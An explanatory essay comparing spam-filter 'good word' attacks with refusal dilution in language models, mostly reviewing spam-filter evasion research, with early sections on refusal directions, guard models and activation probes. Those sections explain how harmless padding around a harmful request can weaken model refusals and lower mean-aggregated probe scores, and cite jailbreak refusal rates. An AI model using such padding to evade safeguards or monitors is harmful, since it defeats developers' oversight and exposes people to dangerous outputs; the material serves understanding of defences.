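# What spam filtering teaches about diluting a language model's refusal with harmless text

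## What do a spam filter and a language model's refusal have in common?

A spam filter automatically sorts incoming email into spam, meaning unsolicited bulk messages, and legitimate mail, called ham. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuses when it declines a request that its developer considers harmful. In the early 2000s, spammers discovered that adding innocent words to a message helps it get past a filter. Similarly, a language model is more likely to comply with a harmful request when harmless text surrounds it. Whether these are the same weakness depends on how each system makes its decision.

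### From word counts to a score

The first recognised spam went out in 1978 to users of Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. By the mid-2000s, spam made up well over half of all email, according to reports cited in *Tightening the net* (Carpinter and Hunt). Many early filters ran on hand-written rules. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes six months of writing such rules. A search for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, but it also caught 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

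A statistical filter works from counts instead. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) trained one on 1,538 messages that people had sorted. Besides words, the filter used some hand-picked phrases and facts such as the type of the sender's domain. On 251 later messages, it caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked none of the legitimate mail.

The filter first cuts each message into tokens, mostly words, plus pieces of the headers and formatting code. Graham's version then counted how often each token occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, doubling the legitimate counts to reduce the chance of blocking legitimate mail. From these counts it calculated the probability that a message containing the token is spam. "Madam" got a probability of 0.99, and "describe", which appeared in none of the spam, got 0.01.

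What remains is to combine the tokens, and here most of these filters used a method called naive Bayes. The naive part is an assumption: once we know whether a message is spam or ham, the presence of one word has no bearing on the presence of any other. This is false of real language, and Sahami and colleagues did not trust the resulting probabilities to be accurate. But the assumption makes the arithmetic very easy. The probabilities for the separate words multiply, so their logarithms add. In the notation of Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 study, with "ham" for their "legit", a message with features $X_1, \dots, X_n$ gets the score

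$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{ham}\mid X)} \;=\; \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{ham})}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Every other term is the weight of one feature, which is positive if the feature is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in ham, and zero if it is equally common in both.

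Graham's filter used only the fifteen tokens furthest from neutral. In one of his examples, an unusual spam, some of these tokens were evidence of spam and others were evidence against it. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a probability of 0.99, or a weight of +4.6 in natural logarithms, while "shortest" and "mandatory" weighed −3.0 each. The fifteen weights added up to about 2.2, which is a probability of 0.9027, just above the filter's spam threshold of 0.9. One more word with the same weight as "shortest" would have replaced the weakest of the fifteen and lowered the probability to about 0.09.

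Like naive Bayes, logistic regression, which the spam literature calls maximum entropy or maxent, adds up one weight per feature and compares the sum with a threshold. The two differ only in how they are trained. Naive Bayes sets each weight from the counts for that feature alone, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together so that the sum predicts the label as well as possible. In logistic regression, two words that always appear together therefore share the weight instead of each receiving it in full. Lowd and Meek trained both kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, with just under 290,000 features. When the two filters wrongly blocked mail at the same rate, the maxent filter missed 31% less spam.

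### Two ways to be wrong

A filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of spam that it lets through. With the weights fixed, moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other. A single accuracy figure is therefore not very informative. Carpinter and Hunt point out that a filter with 99% accuracy is far more useful if its errors are all missed spam than if they are all blocked legitimate mail.

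The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose losing a legitimate message is $\lambda$ times as bad as delivering a spam. If a message is spam with probability $p$, blocking it has an expected harm of $\lambda(1-p)$ and delivering it has an expected harm of $p$, so blocking is better when $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 9$ the threshold is 0.9, which Graham used, and with $\lambda = 999$ it is 0.999, which Sahami and colleagues used. Carpinter and Hunt found that both ratios were commonly used but found no evidence for either. Graham thought a lost message was about ten times as bad as a delivered spam for most users, but added that the exact threshold hardly mattered in practice because few messages scored near the middle.

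### Where a harmful request can be stopped

A language model also works on tokens, here words or pieces of words, and it writes by predicting one token after another. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, which encode information about the token and the text before it. Attention carries information from one token to another. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens in view, and these weights sum to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the rest.

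Developers can stop a harmful request with the model's own trained refusal, a separate guard model, or a probe on the model's activations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system that uses all three.

A language model learns to refuse unsafe requests from examples and rewards in training. Its refusal is text that it writes, not a verdict from a separate part of the model. Even so, researchers have found a direction in the model's activations that affects refusal. They compute it by averaging the activations for requests the model should refuse and subtracting the average for harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding such a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and that removing it suppresses refusal of harmful ones. *Minionese* also covers later work that found several such directions instead of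 one. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) links the concentration of refusal in a single direction, in one small model, to training data whose refusals repeatedly open with the same words.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven directions for different sorts of refusal. The directions differed geometrically, yet pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike more often. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it is like sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. The model's tendency to refuse therefore behaves much like a filter's threshold, though nobody chose a number for it. Developers can now also train models to allow some control over this tendency. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6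 Astra can apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests still fail to refuse some of them. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

A guard model is a separate classifier, often a smaller language model, that reads the main model's input or output and labels it safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measures the guard model's verdict as a margin: the raw score for the token "unsafe" minus the raw score for the token "safe". Because of how language models turn raw scores into probabilities, this margin is the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe". The left side of the naive Bayes formula is the same kind of quantity, but the right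 side has no equivalent in a guard model, which has no fixed weight for each word and computes its score through many layers of attention. A flagged request is also not always refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that hand flagged requests to a less capable model.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input instead of the text. It adds little computation because the main model produces those activations anyway. According to Anthropic, a whole safeguard system with a probe as its first stage adds roughly 1% more computation. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a logistic regression that uses activations in place of words. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

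Such a probe produces a score at every token, so a developer who wants one verdict on a whole text needs a rule for combining the scores, called the aggregation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes that take the mean over all tokens with probes that take the maximum, among other designs. The choice matters a great deal when someone pads the text. If ten tokens score 5 and ninety score 0, the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 5. Adding 900 tokens that score 0 lowers the mean to 0.05 but doesn't change the maximum. Neutral padding doesn't change a plain sum either, as in naive Bayes, because the sum falls only if the added tokens have negative scores. A spammer trying to get past naive Bayes therefore needs words that count as evidence of legitimate mail, whereas neutral filler is enough to lower a mean.

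### The shared weakness

All of these systems combine many small pieces of evidence into one score and compare it with a threshold, though this describes trained refusal more loosely than the rest. The person who wants a particular verdict also writes the input. Graham saw early on that a filter has to be judged by how well it would do against spammers who knew exactly how it worked. A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that they had only two options, to use fewer bad tokens or to add more good ones. Adding good tokens is attractive because spammers can leave the sales pitch unchanged.

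In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email to a spam message so that a filter classifies it as legitimate. Lowd and Meek found that a few dozen words could be enough. In refusal dilution, harmless text around a harmful request weakens a model's refusal or a guard model's detection. The term covers this effect whatever its cause. Chen and colleagues measured it in 15 guard models.

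### Where the comparison could break

A spam filter only sorts a message into a folder, and a person who then reads it can skip the padding. A language model also has to write an answer, which can be partly harmful, or helpful in a harmless way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from a yes-or-no boundary and began to penalise unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. In naive Bayes, the score determines the verdict, but a language model's assessment of harm doesn't always determine whether it refuses. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the activations, so a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful.

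Adding a paragraph of news to an advertisement for pills doesn't change what is being advertised, but the text around a request to a language model can change what the request means. Anthropic notes that in cybersecurity, an authorised test and a break-in can involve some of the same actions, and that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) builds a test around this distinction, using sets of prompts that keep the underlying task roughly fixed and vary the intent from benign through dual-use (open to good or bad purposes) to malicious. A safeguard that ignored harmless context altogether would misjudge some of these prompts, but if a safeguard gives weight to context, an attacker can try to influence it by adding harmless text.

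The two also differ in how much harm a missed detection does. A missed spam takes about a second to delete, by Graham's estimate, so filter builders set their thresholds to protect legitimate mail. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected and accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which implies a cost ratio $\lambda$ far below 1. In Anthropic's tests, an update in August 2026 then cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Yet developers cannot block freely across all their traffic. The system Cunningham and colleagues built flags 0.05% of traffic, and they considered an earlier version's 0.38% refusal rate high enough to limit its use.

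## How do harmless words get spam past a filter?

When a filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, a spammer can append harmless words with negative weights until the total drops below the threshold. How many words this takes depends on how negative their weights are and how the filter combines them.

### The sum

Lowd and Meek put their two filters, naive Bayes and maxent, on a common scale. They set each threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of the legitimate mail in a test set of 10,000 messages. (Some of that 10% was labelling error, since users sometimes mark wanted mail as spam.) Then they scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding a word with a weight of −0.01 lowers a message's score by 1% of the amount needed to get the median blocked spam through. Adding a list of words whose weights sum to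 −1 gets that message and every lower-scoring blocked spam past the filter, which is half the spam it had been catching.

The table below gives one example with invented weights. The score is the distance above the threshold, so the filter blocks any message that scores above zero.

| Word | Weight | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| pills | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| cheap | +0.35 | 0.85 |
| order | +0.20 | 1.05 |
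| today | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| *added:* meeting | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| *added:* attached | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| *added:* Thursday | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| *added:* regards | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| *added:* minutes | −0.15 | −0.05 |

The words "cheap" and "pills" still count fully against the advertisement, but the five ordinary office words outweigh them. Each office word lowers the spam score by the same amount whatever message it is added to, so a spammer who has found one good list can reuse it in any spam. Repeating "meeting" would not help against Lowd and Meek's maxent filter, which records only whether a word is present.

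Real weights were mostly smaller than these. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13, so even a spammer who knew the best words needed at least eight to get the median spam through. In the maxent filter it was −0.63, so two words could in principle be enough. The average good word weighed about −0.02 in both filters, so a spammer would need a little over forty of them. The maxent filter missed less spam to begin with, but it was more vulnerable to a spammer who could find its strongest good words.

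### What the filter counts

Not every filter adds up all the words. Graham's filter, which used only the fifteen tokens furthest from neutral, combined their probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$ as

$$\frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

Suppose a spam message has fifteen tokens with a spam probability of 0.97 each, and the spammer adds words with a probability of 0.3, which are mild evidence of ham. If the filter summed the weights of all the words, about sixty such additions would bring the message under Graham's threshold of 0.9. Under Graham's rule, which counts only the fifteen tokens furthest from neutral, even sixty thousand would have no effect, because 0.3 is closer to neutral than 0.97 is. Seven words with a probability of 0.01 would be enough, though, because they would replace seven of the 0.97 tokens and outweigh the remaining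 eight.

The rule therefore excludes weak evidence, but a few words strongly associated with legitimate mail can still get spam past the filter. Asked about random filler, Graham replied in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that neutral words would, for this reason, not help a spammer who left the incriminating ones in. But he assigned a spam probability of only 0.01 to any reasonably common word that had appeared in legitimate mail and never in spam, so strong words were available.

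POPFile, an open-source filter, used every token in a message except those on a list of very common words, and it counted a word each time it appeared. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited this in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, an article in the trade journal *Virus Bulletin*. They took a real pharmacy spam to which POPFile gave a spam probability of 0.9998, and added the word "one" a thousand times. POPFile then put the probability of spam at about $6 \times 10^{-59}$, even though "one" was very nearly neutral in that user's mail, with a probability of 0.464 for spam and 0.536 for ham.

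In natural logarithms, the original message had log-odds of +8.7 of being spam, and each added "one" has a weight of $\log(0.464/0.536)$, or about −0.14. A thousand of them add up to roughly −143, which far outweighs the rest of the message. Sixty-one would have been enough to make ham the more likely label.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming examined the word counts of several long-time POPFile users. Of the hundred most common English words, excluding those POPFile ignored, between 50% and 80% leaned towards ham (legitimate mail). A spammer could therefore pick a common word at random, repeat it, and expect to get through 50% to 80% of the time, whereas POPFile users normally reported missing less than 1% of spam. They proposed ignoring more common words, capping the number of times one word can count, or dropping words that barely favoured spam or ham. Other filters of the time, such as SpamBayes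 and DSPAM, already ignored repeats within a message.

SpamBayes also combined its evidence differently. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2004 study by Wittel and Wu, reports that the filter computed separate scores for spam and ham and derived the final probability from the two. It could also label a message "unsure", so padding had to move a spam message past that label before the filter accepted it as ham.

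A filter can also limit how much the words count. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, added points from many separate checks and blocked a message at 5 points. One of these checks was a statistical word filter, which could contribute between −2.6 and +3.5 points. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues tested removing suspicious words instead of adding harmless ones. They replaced suspicious words in 100 spams with innocent synonyms and, in the most aggressive version, disguised the spelling of some others. That version cut the share of messages with the highest word score from 30% to 2%. Yet few additional messages got past SpamAssassin as a whole, because some contained a blocklisted link that added more than 10 points by itself. The limit also applies to adding harmless words, because no number of them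 can bring the word filter's contribution below −2.6 points.

### Irrelevant words and innocent words

Padding can either be irrelevant or count as evidence that a message is legitimate. Graham made this distinction in December 2002, in a passage quoted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), which uses "poisoning" for both padding and corrupting the training data. Graham argued that to outweigh the incriminating words, spammers would need words that occur disproportionately often in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. These words differ from person to person, and Graham thought spammers had no way of discovering them.

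Several researchers then tested how often a spammer could get past a filter by guessing which words to add. They called this a passive attack. In an active attack, the spammer also learns from which messages the filter blocks. Graham-Cumming presented the first of these results at a conference in 2004. He added random words to a short spam and sent the variants through the POPFile filter, and only 0.04% got through.

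Wittel and Wu published a less reassuring result the same year. They took a short spam, little more than a line about removing spyware and a link, and added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions for each length. In one series they drew the words at random from a dictionary, and in the other from a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed. They ran all the versions through SpamBayes and CRM114, another statistical filter.

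CRM114 caught every version. The common words even made it rate the message as more likely to be spam. Wittel and Wu thought this might be because the words happened to form sequences that the filter had learned to treat as bad. SpamBayes did much worse. With 50 common words added, it labelled 16 of the 1,000 versions as spam and marked the other 984 as unsure. With 100, it accepted 943 as ham. Dictionary words worked less efficiently, and adding 400 got only 858 versions accepted. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped slightly, cutting the 943 to 735.

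Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get the spam past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past, since SpamBayes labelled none of those versions as ham. Graham-Cumming also reports a more serious criticism, that the test message had hardly any headers, which most such filters rely on heavily. A real spam would have contained more evidence for the padding to outweigh. All the versions also came from a single message, so the experiment shows that the attack can work but not how often.

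Lowd and Meek's experiment is much stronger on this point, because it covers all the spam that a filter trained on real Hotmail messages had blocked. They compared ways of choosing words that differ in how much evidence of innocence the words carry:

- A dictionary attack adds random words from a dictionary.
- A frequent word attack adds the words that occur most often in ordinary English. Spammers can't easily get hold of other people's legitimate mail, so Lowd and Meek used public substitutes: Reuters news articles from 1987, collections of written and spoken British English, and messages from the Usenet discussion groups in 1992.
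- A frequency ratio attack starts from the same collections but ranks each word by how much more often it occurs there than in spam. For the spam counts, Lowd and Meek used a public archive of spam from April 2004.

From the typical weight of the words on each list, they calculated how many words it would take to reach −1.

| Choice of words | Source | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dictionary | −132 | −555 |
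| Frequent | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Frequent | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Frequent | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Frequent | Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Frequency ratio | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Frequency ratio | Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Frequency ratio | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Frequency ratio | Usenet | 257 | 149 |

The negative numbers in the first row mean that random words hurt the spammer. Adding 132 of them would move the median spam one point further above the naive Bayes threshold. By 2004 most email was spam and a lot of spam already contained random words, so an obscure word was more likely to have come from a spammer than from a legitimate sender. Guillion and Graham-Cumming add that legitimate mail draws on a narrower vocabulary. Padding unrelated to the advertisement can therefore still be evidence of spam if enough spammers have used it.

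This doesn't fit well with Wittel and Wu's result, where dictionary words did help against SpamBayes. They suggested that the training mail or the scoring might explain why their result differed from Graham-Cumming's. The amount of training mail may also have mattered. Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on only 3,000 spams, in which most dictionary words would rarely have appeared, while Lowd and Meek's filters had learned from half a million messages.

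Frequent words worked, but the spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them, which makes the email very long. These words are common in both legitimate mail and spam, so each one is close to neutral. Wittel and Wu needed far fewer because their spam was tiny and they had removed the spammy words from their list, which made their attack partly a frequency ratio attack.

Words chosen by frequency ratio worked best, with as few as 112 needed for naive Bayes and 149 for maxent, because the ratio is almost the same quantity that naive Bayes uses as a weight, with public text in place of the ham. A spammer with the filter's own training data and settings could calculate its weights exactly. Old newswire was a good enough substitute to cut the number of words needed by a factor of twelve for naive Bayes. The best source for one filter was the worst for the other, but a spammer who didn't know which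 filter was in use could still have chosen spoken English, where 256 words were enough for either.

These figures are extrapolations from typical weights, not counts of delivered messages, and several of the frequent-word figures exceed the length of the list they come from. They are also for the median blocked spam, so a less blatant message needs fewer words. A spammer who could test the filter needed even fewer, in some cases a few dozen or less.

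Graham's argument is partly right. Lowd and Meek's filters served all Hotmail users, so the innocent words were the ones those users had in common, and public text was a fair guide to them. A filter trained on one person's mail can give large negative weights to words that no outsider would guess. Wittel and Wu likewise thought that an organisation using one configuration for everybody was an easier target. The POPFile result shows that a spammer could still know something about personal filters, because many of the same common words leaned towards ham in most users' filters, but only slightly. That slight lean helped a spammer only because POPFile let one word count a thousand times.

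### Padding with real messages

Spammers can add whole passages from legitimate messages instead of choosing words one at a time. Such a passage contains good words in natural proportions, and the spammer doesn't need to know which words those are. In *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack* (2006, first presented in 2005), Webb, Chitti and Pu combined spam with portions of real legitimate messages and called the result camouflage. Their collection held about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones.

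In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) tested naive Bayes, a support vector machine (which learns a boundary between the two classes), LogitBoost (which combines many simple rules) and the open-source filter SpamProbe. They report that each filter reached an accuracy as high as 98% on unmodified mail. On spam camouflaged with legitimate text, accuracy fell to between 50% and 75%. Some of these messages contained twice as much spam as legitimate text, and others half as much.

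The drop across all four filters matters because they don't all combine words the way naive Bayes does. Any filter trained on unmixed examples of spam and ham has to give one verdict on a message that contains both. The experiment made the spammer's task easier in one respect, because it used legitimate mail, which Lowd and Meek assumed spammers would find hard to get. Training on camouflaged messages improved the results.

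Real sentences also get round filters that look for blocks of unrelated words. Karlberger and colleagues note that such a block is itself a sign of spam, and that algorithms existed to detect it. Lowd and Meek had already suggested that a spammer could avoid detection by searching the internet for paragraphs rich in the right words, or by having a language model write sentences around them.

### Newer spam classifiers

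Filters built on neural networks take word order and context into account, so a word no longer has one fixed weight. Two studies from 2025 tested whether added text can still get spam past them.

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, to classify email. They used the Enron collection of business mail and LingSpam, which comes mainly from a mailing list for linguists. To find good words, they trained an older kind of filter on the same collections and kept the words that appeared only in legitimate email and most changed the filter's classifications. This gave 11 words for Enron and 23 for LingSpam. They inserted these words at different points in spam, either as a list or in sentences.

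The fully trained models missed between 1% and 3% of spam without the added words. They missed 100% when the words came at the very beginning, in every combination of model, collection and format. They missed between 33% and 52% when the words came after the first sentence, and between 2% and 10% when the words came at the end. Tang and Li attribute this difference to the way language models use earlier text to interpret what follows.

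Truncation is a simpler explanation that may account for much of the pattern. Tang and Li cut every message to its first 32 tokens. Rare words and names usually break up into several tokens each, so a list of 11 or 23 of them at the start could have used up most or all of that space and left the filter with hardly any spam to read. Words at the end of a longer message would have been cut off. The explanation from earlier context also fits BERT poorly, because BERT reads in both directions. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence that good words can outweigh spam that the model actually reads.

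The Enron list included "kaminski", a surname, and "enrononline", the name of a company product. Graham had thought words like these would protect a personal filter, but Tang and Li could find them because they had the recipients' mail.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, gave their filters much more text to read, up to 350 words after removing very common ones. They trained six neural filters on Enron mail and added a legitimate sentence to each spam, choosing the sentences with the help of word scores from one of the filters. The damage was real but much smaller. The share of missed spam rose from 1.1% to 18.3% in a plain feed-forward network and from 5.0% to 16.0% in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. In a network that reads the words in sequence, it rose only from 1.2% to 2.8%. (The study's tables label missed spam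 as false positives, and the row for one of the six filters, a convolutional network, appears to have its figures swapped.)

One of the other filters, a small transformer, averages its activations over the whole text before deciding. Irrelevant padding should affect averaging more than any other rule, yet the filter's miss rate only doubled, from 2.5% to 5.1%. A single sentence may be too short to change the average much. Neither study tested adding neutral text of the same length, so we can't separate the effect of innocent words from the effect of extra words in general.

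Tang and Li point out that padding at the top of an email puts off the recipient, which gives spammers a reason to put it further down. Spammers can also use formatting to avoid this problem. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) describes attackers who use a message's formatting code to insert text that filters read but recipients never see.

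## What can an attacker gain by testing the filter, and can a defender plan for it?

Even the best of Lowd and Meek's guessed word lists needed more than 100 words to get the median blocked spam past either filter. In an active attack, a spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages to it, see which ones arrive, and build the word list from that instead of guessing.

### Testing words one at a time

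In 2004, Graham-Cumming proposed a simple way to find words that get spam past a filter: send thousands of copies of a spam, each with a few random words added, and reuse the words from the copies that get through. Lowd and Meek pointed out that the spammer learns very little if the filter blocks every copy, because a good word changes the verdict only when the message was already close to the threshold. Their own attack therefore begins by constructing a message near the threshold.

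The attacker takes one legitimate message that the filter accepts and one spam that it blocks. They turn the first into the second a word at a time, removing words that appear only in the legitimate message and then adding words from the spam, and test each version. At some point the filter blocks a version. That version and the one before it differ by a single word, so both are probably near the threshold.

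The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that the filter only just blocks. Suppose this version scores 0.02 above the threshold, on the scale where the median blocked spam scores 1 above. Adding a word with a weight of −0.05 gets the message accepted, so the attacker lists that word as good, but a near-neutral word with a weight of −0.01 isn't enough and is left off. Lowd and Meek called this the First-N attack because it stops once it has found a set number of good words. It can fail if the two versions differ by a word with such a large weight that almost no other word can offset it, but this was rare, and the attacker can start again from another pair of messages.

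In the Best-N attack, the attacker uses spammy words to look for the strongest good words. Adding a spammy word with a weight of +0.10 to the barely blocked message raises its score to 0.12, so only good words stronger than that can get it accepted. Each spammy word tested separates stronger good words from weaker ones, until the attacker has narrowed them to roughly the best N.

Lowd and Meek ran both attacks 100 times against each filter, using a 23,000-word dictionary. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages were needed to find those words.

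| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| First-N | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Best-N | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

Best-N halves the number of words but takes 16 to 20 times as many tests. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how much spam the attacker will send using the word list. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

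They also tested the lists on actual messages by adding random words from a list of 1,000 to each blocked spam message until it got through or they had added 100 words. With First-N lists, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before and the maxent filter 99.8% less. With Best-N lists, the figures were 87% and 99.9%.

### The more accurate filter was easier to defeat

Maxent was more accurate than naive Bayes when neither was under attack, and the best list of words guessed without testing the filter had to be longer to beat it. When the attacker could test the filter, maxent took fewer words to beat. Even the quick First-N attack on maxent needed fewer words than the slow Best-N attack on naive Bayes.

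Maxent's strongest good words weigh far more than those of naive Bayes. An attacker guessing from old newswire will mostly miss them, but one who can test the filter will find them. When Lowd and Meek trained a maxent filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many tests, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped further, but the filter would then have missed more spam when nobody was attacking.

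Protecting legitimate mail also made the filters easier to evade. Lowd and Meek briefly tried filters that wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate mail instead of 10%, and these were more vulnerable to good words. This is expected, since with a higher threshold, the scores of most blocked spam don't have to fall as far for it to get through.

### Noisy verdicts

These attacks rely on consistent verdicts, so a defender might deliberately make some verdicts wrong. Lowd and Meek thought this would defeat their algorithms as written but not a slightly more patient attacker. Suppose the filter gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random. An attacker who sends every test five times and takes the majority verdict will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The attack takes five times as many messages, but the filter also misjudges roughly an extra tenth of everybody's mail.

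The defender could instead add noise only near the threshold, which does less damage to ordinary mail. But an attacker who gets inconsistent verdicts on a message can then tell that it is near the threshold, which is what they needed to find out.

A subtler scheme is to train two filters and choose between them at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, considered an attacker who trains a copy of this system on its verdicts. If the two filters disagree on a share $\Delta$ of messages and the defender uses the first with probability $p$, even the best copy will be wrong about a share $\Delta \min(p, 1-p)$ of the messages. This error is largest when the defender uses each filter half the time.

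Randomising between two good filters gives little protection because they rarely disagree. If their error rates are 2% and 3%, they can disagree on at most 5% of messages, so the attacker's copy is wrong about at most 2.5%. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, an attacker who designs a message to get past one of these filters still succeeds at least 97.5% of the time. Two worse filters would confuse the attacker more, but nobody would want to use them. The experiments showed the same trade-off. Randomising made copying harder when the defender had little training data, but the benefit faded as more data made the two filters alike.

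Vorobeychik and Li concluded that a defender facing an attack on one chosen target should choose between the filters at random, with equal probability. Against indiscriminate attacks, which is how they classed most spam, it is usually better to use the more accurate filter every time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proves that standard attack algorithms can't be relied on to find the weak points of randomised groups of linear classifiers, so a poor test may make such a defence look stronger than it is.

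### How few tests are enough?

First-N and Best-N worked on two particular filters. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines what an attacker can be sure of achieving against a class of filters. It calls the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), although the attacker only has to find a way past the filter with few changes to the message, not reconstruct the filter.

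The attacker has an ideal message, such as the spam with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the filter blocks message $x$ and 0 if it accepts it, and let $a(x)$ be the cost of sending $x$ instead of the ideal message. The minimal adversarial cost is then the cost of the cheapest message that gets through:

$$\text{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

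The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can test any others. A class of filters is ACRE $k$-learnable if some method always finds an accepted message whose cost is at most $k$ times the minimum, using a polynomial number of tests. The polynomial is in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. This limit rules out testing every combination of words, since $n$ words have $2^n$ combinations.

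A filter that accepts exactly two messages and blocks everything else would pass this test of security. An attacker who knows only the less useful of the two messages can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search. Such a filter would be useless for email, however, and Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers, including naive Bayes and maxent, are much less secure.

In the first case, each feature can have any numerical value, and the cost of changing it is proportional to the size of the change. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other feature at the same cost would lower the score by less. To find that feature, the attacker starts near the threshold and moves one feature at a time until the verdict changes. The further a feature has to move, the smaller its weight. By repeatedly halving the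 range in which the verdict changes, the attacker can measure each weight with few tests and get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The attack on POPFile, which repeated one word a thousand times, used a similar weakness in a filter that counted every repetition.

Most filters of the time recorded only whether a word was present. These Boolean features make the attacker's problem harder, because repeating a word has no further effect. Even determining whether a given word can affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. A word with a tiny weight matters only in a message whose other words bring the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a message amounts to solving the subset sum problem, which asks whether any numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a particular total.

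The attacker can get around this, because they don't need to know every weight. Suppose each word added or removed costs 1. The attacker starts with the accepted message and treats it as a long list of changes to the ideal spam. They then shorten the list in two ways, testing each time that the filter still accepts the result:

- drop a change that turns out to be unnecessary
- replace two changes with a single new one

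Once neither is possible, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest one that works. If a list less than half as long existed, its strongest change would do more than the two weakest changes on the attacker's list combined, so the attacker could still have replaced those two with it. (The full proof also deals with changes that appear on both lists.) Linear filters with Boolean features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable when all changes cost the same.

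In practice the method did better than this guarantee. Lowd and Meek ran it 1,000 times for each combination of their two Hotmail filters and three word lists. With the 23,000-word dictionary, the typical disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maxent. At least half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded 1.5 times the minimum. The median number of tests was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maxent. Using only the 1,000 most common words in the training mail cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but lengthened the disguises to 34 and 12 changes. The attacker could swap words only in the body of the email, and in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maxent runs never found the first pair of messages on either side of the threshold. The figures above leave out those runs.

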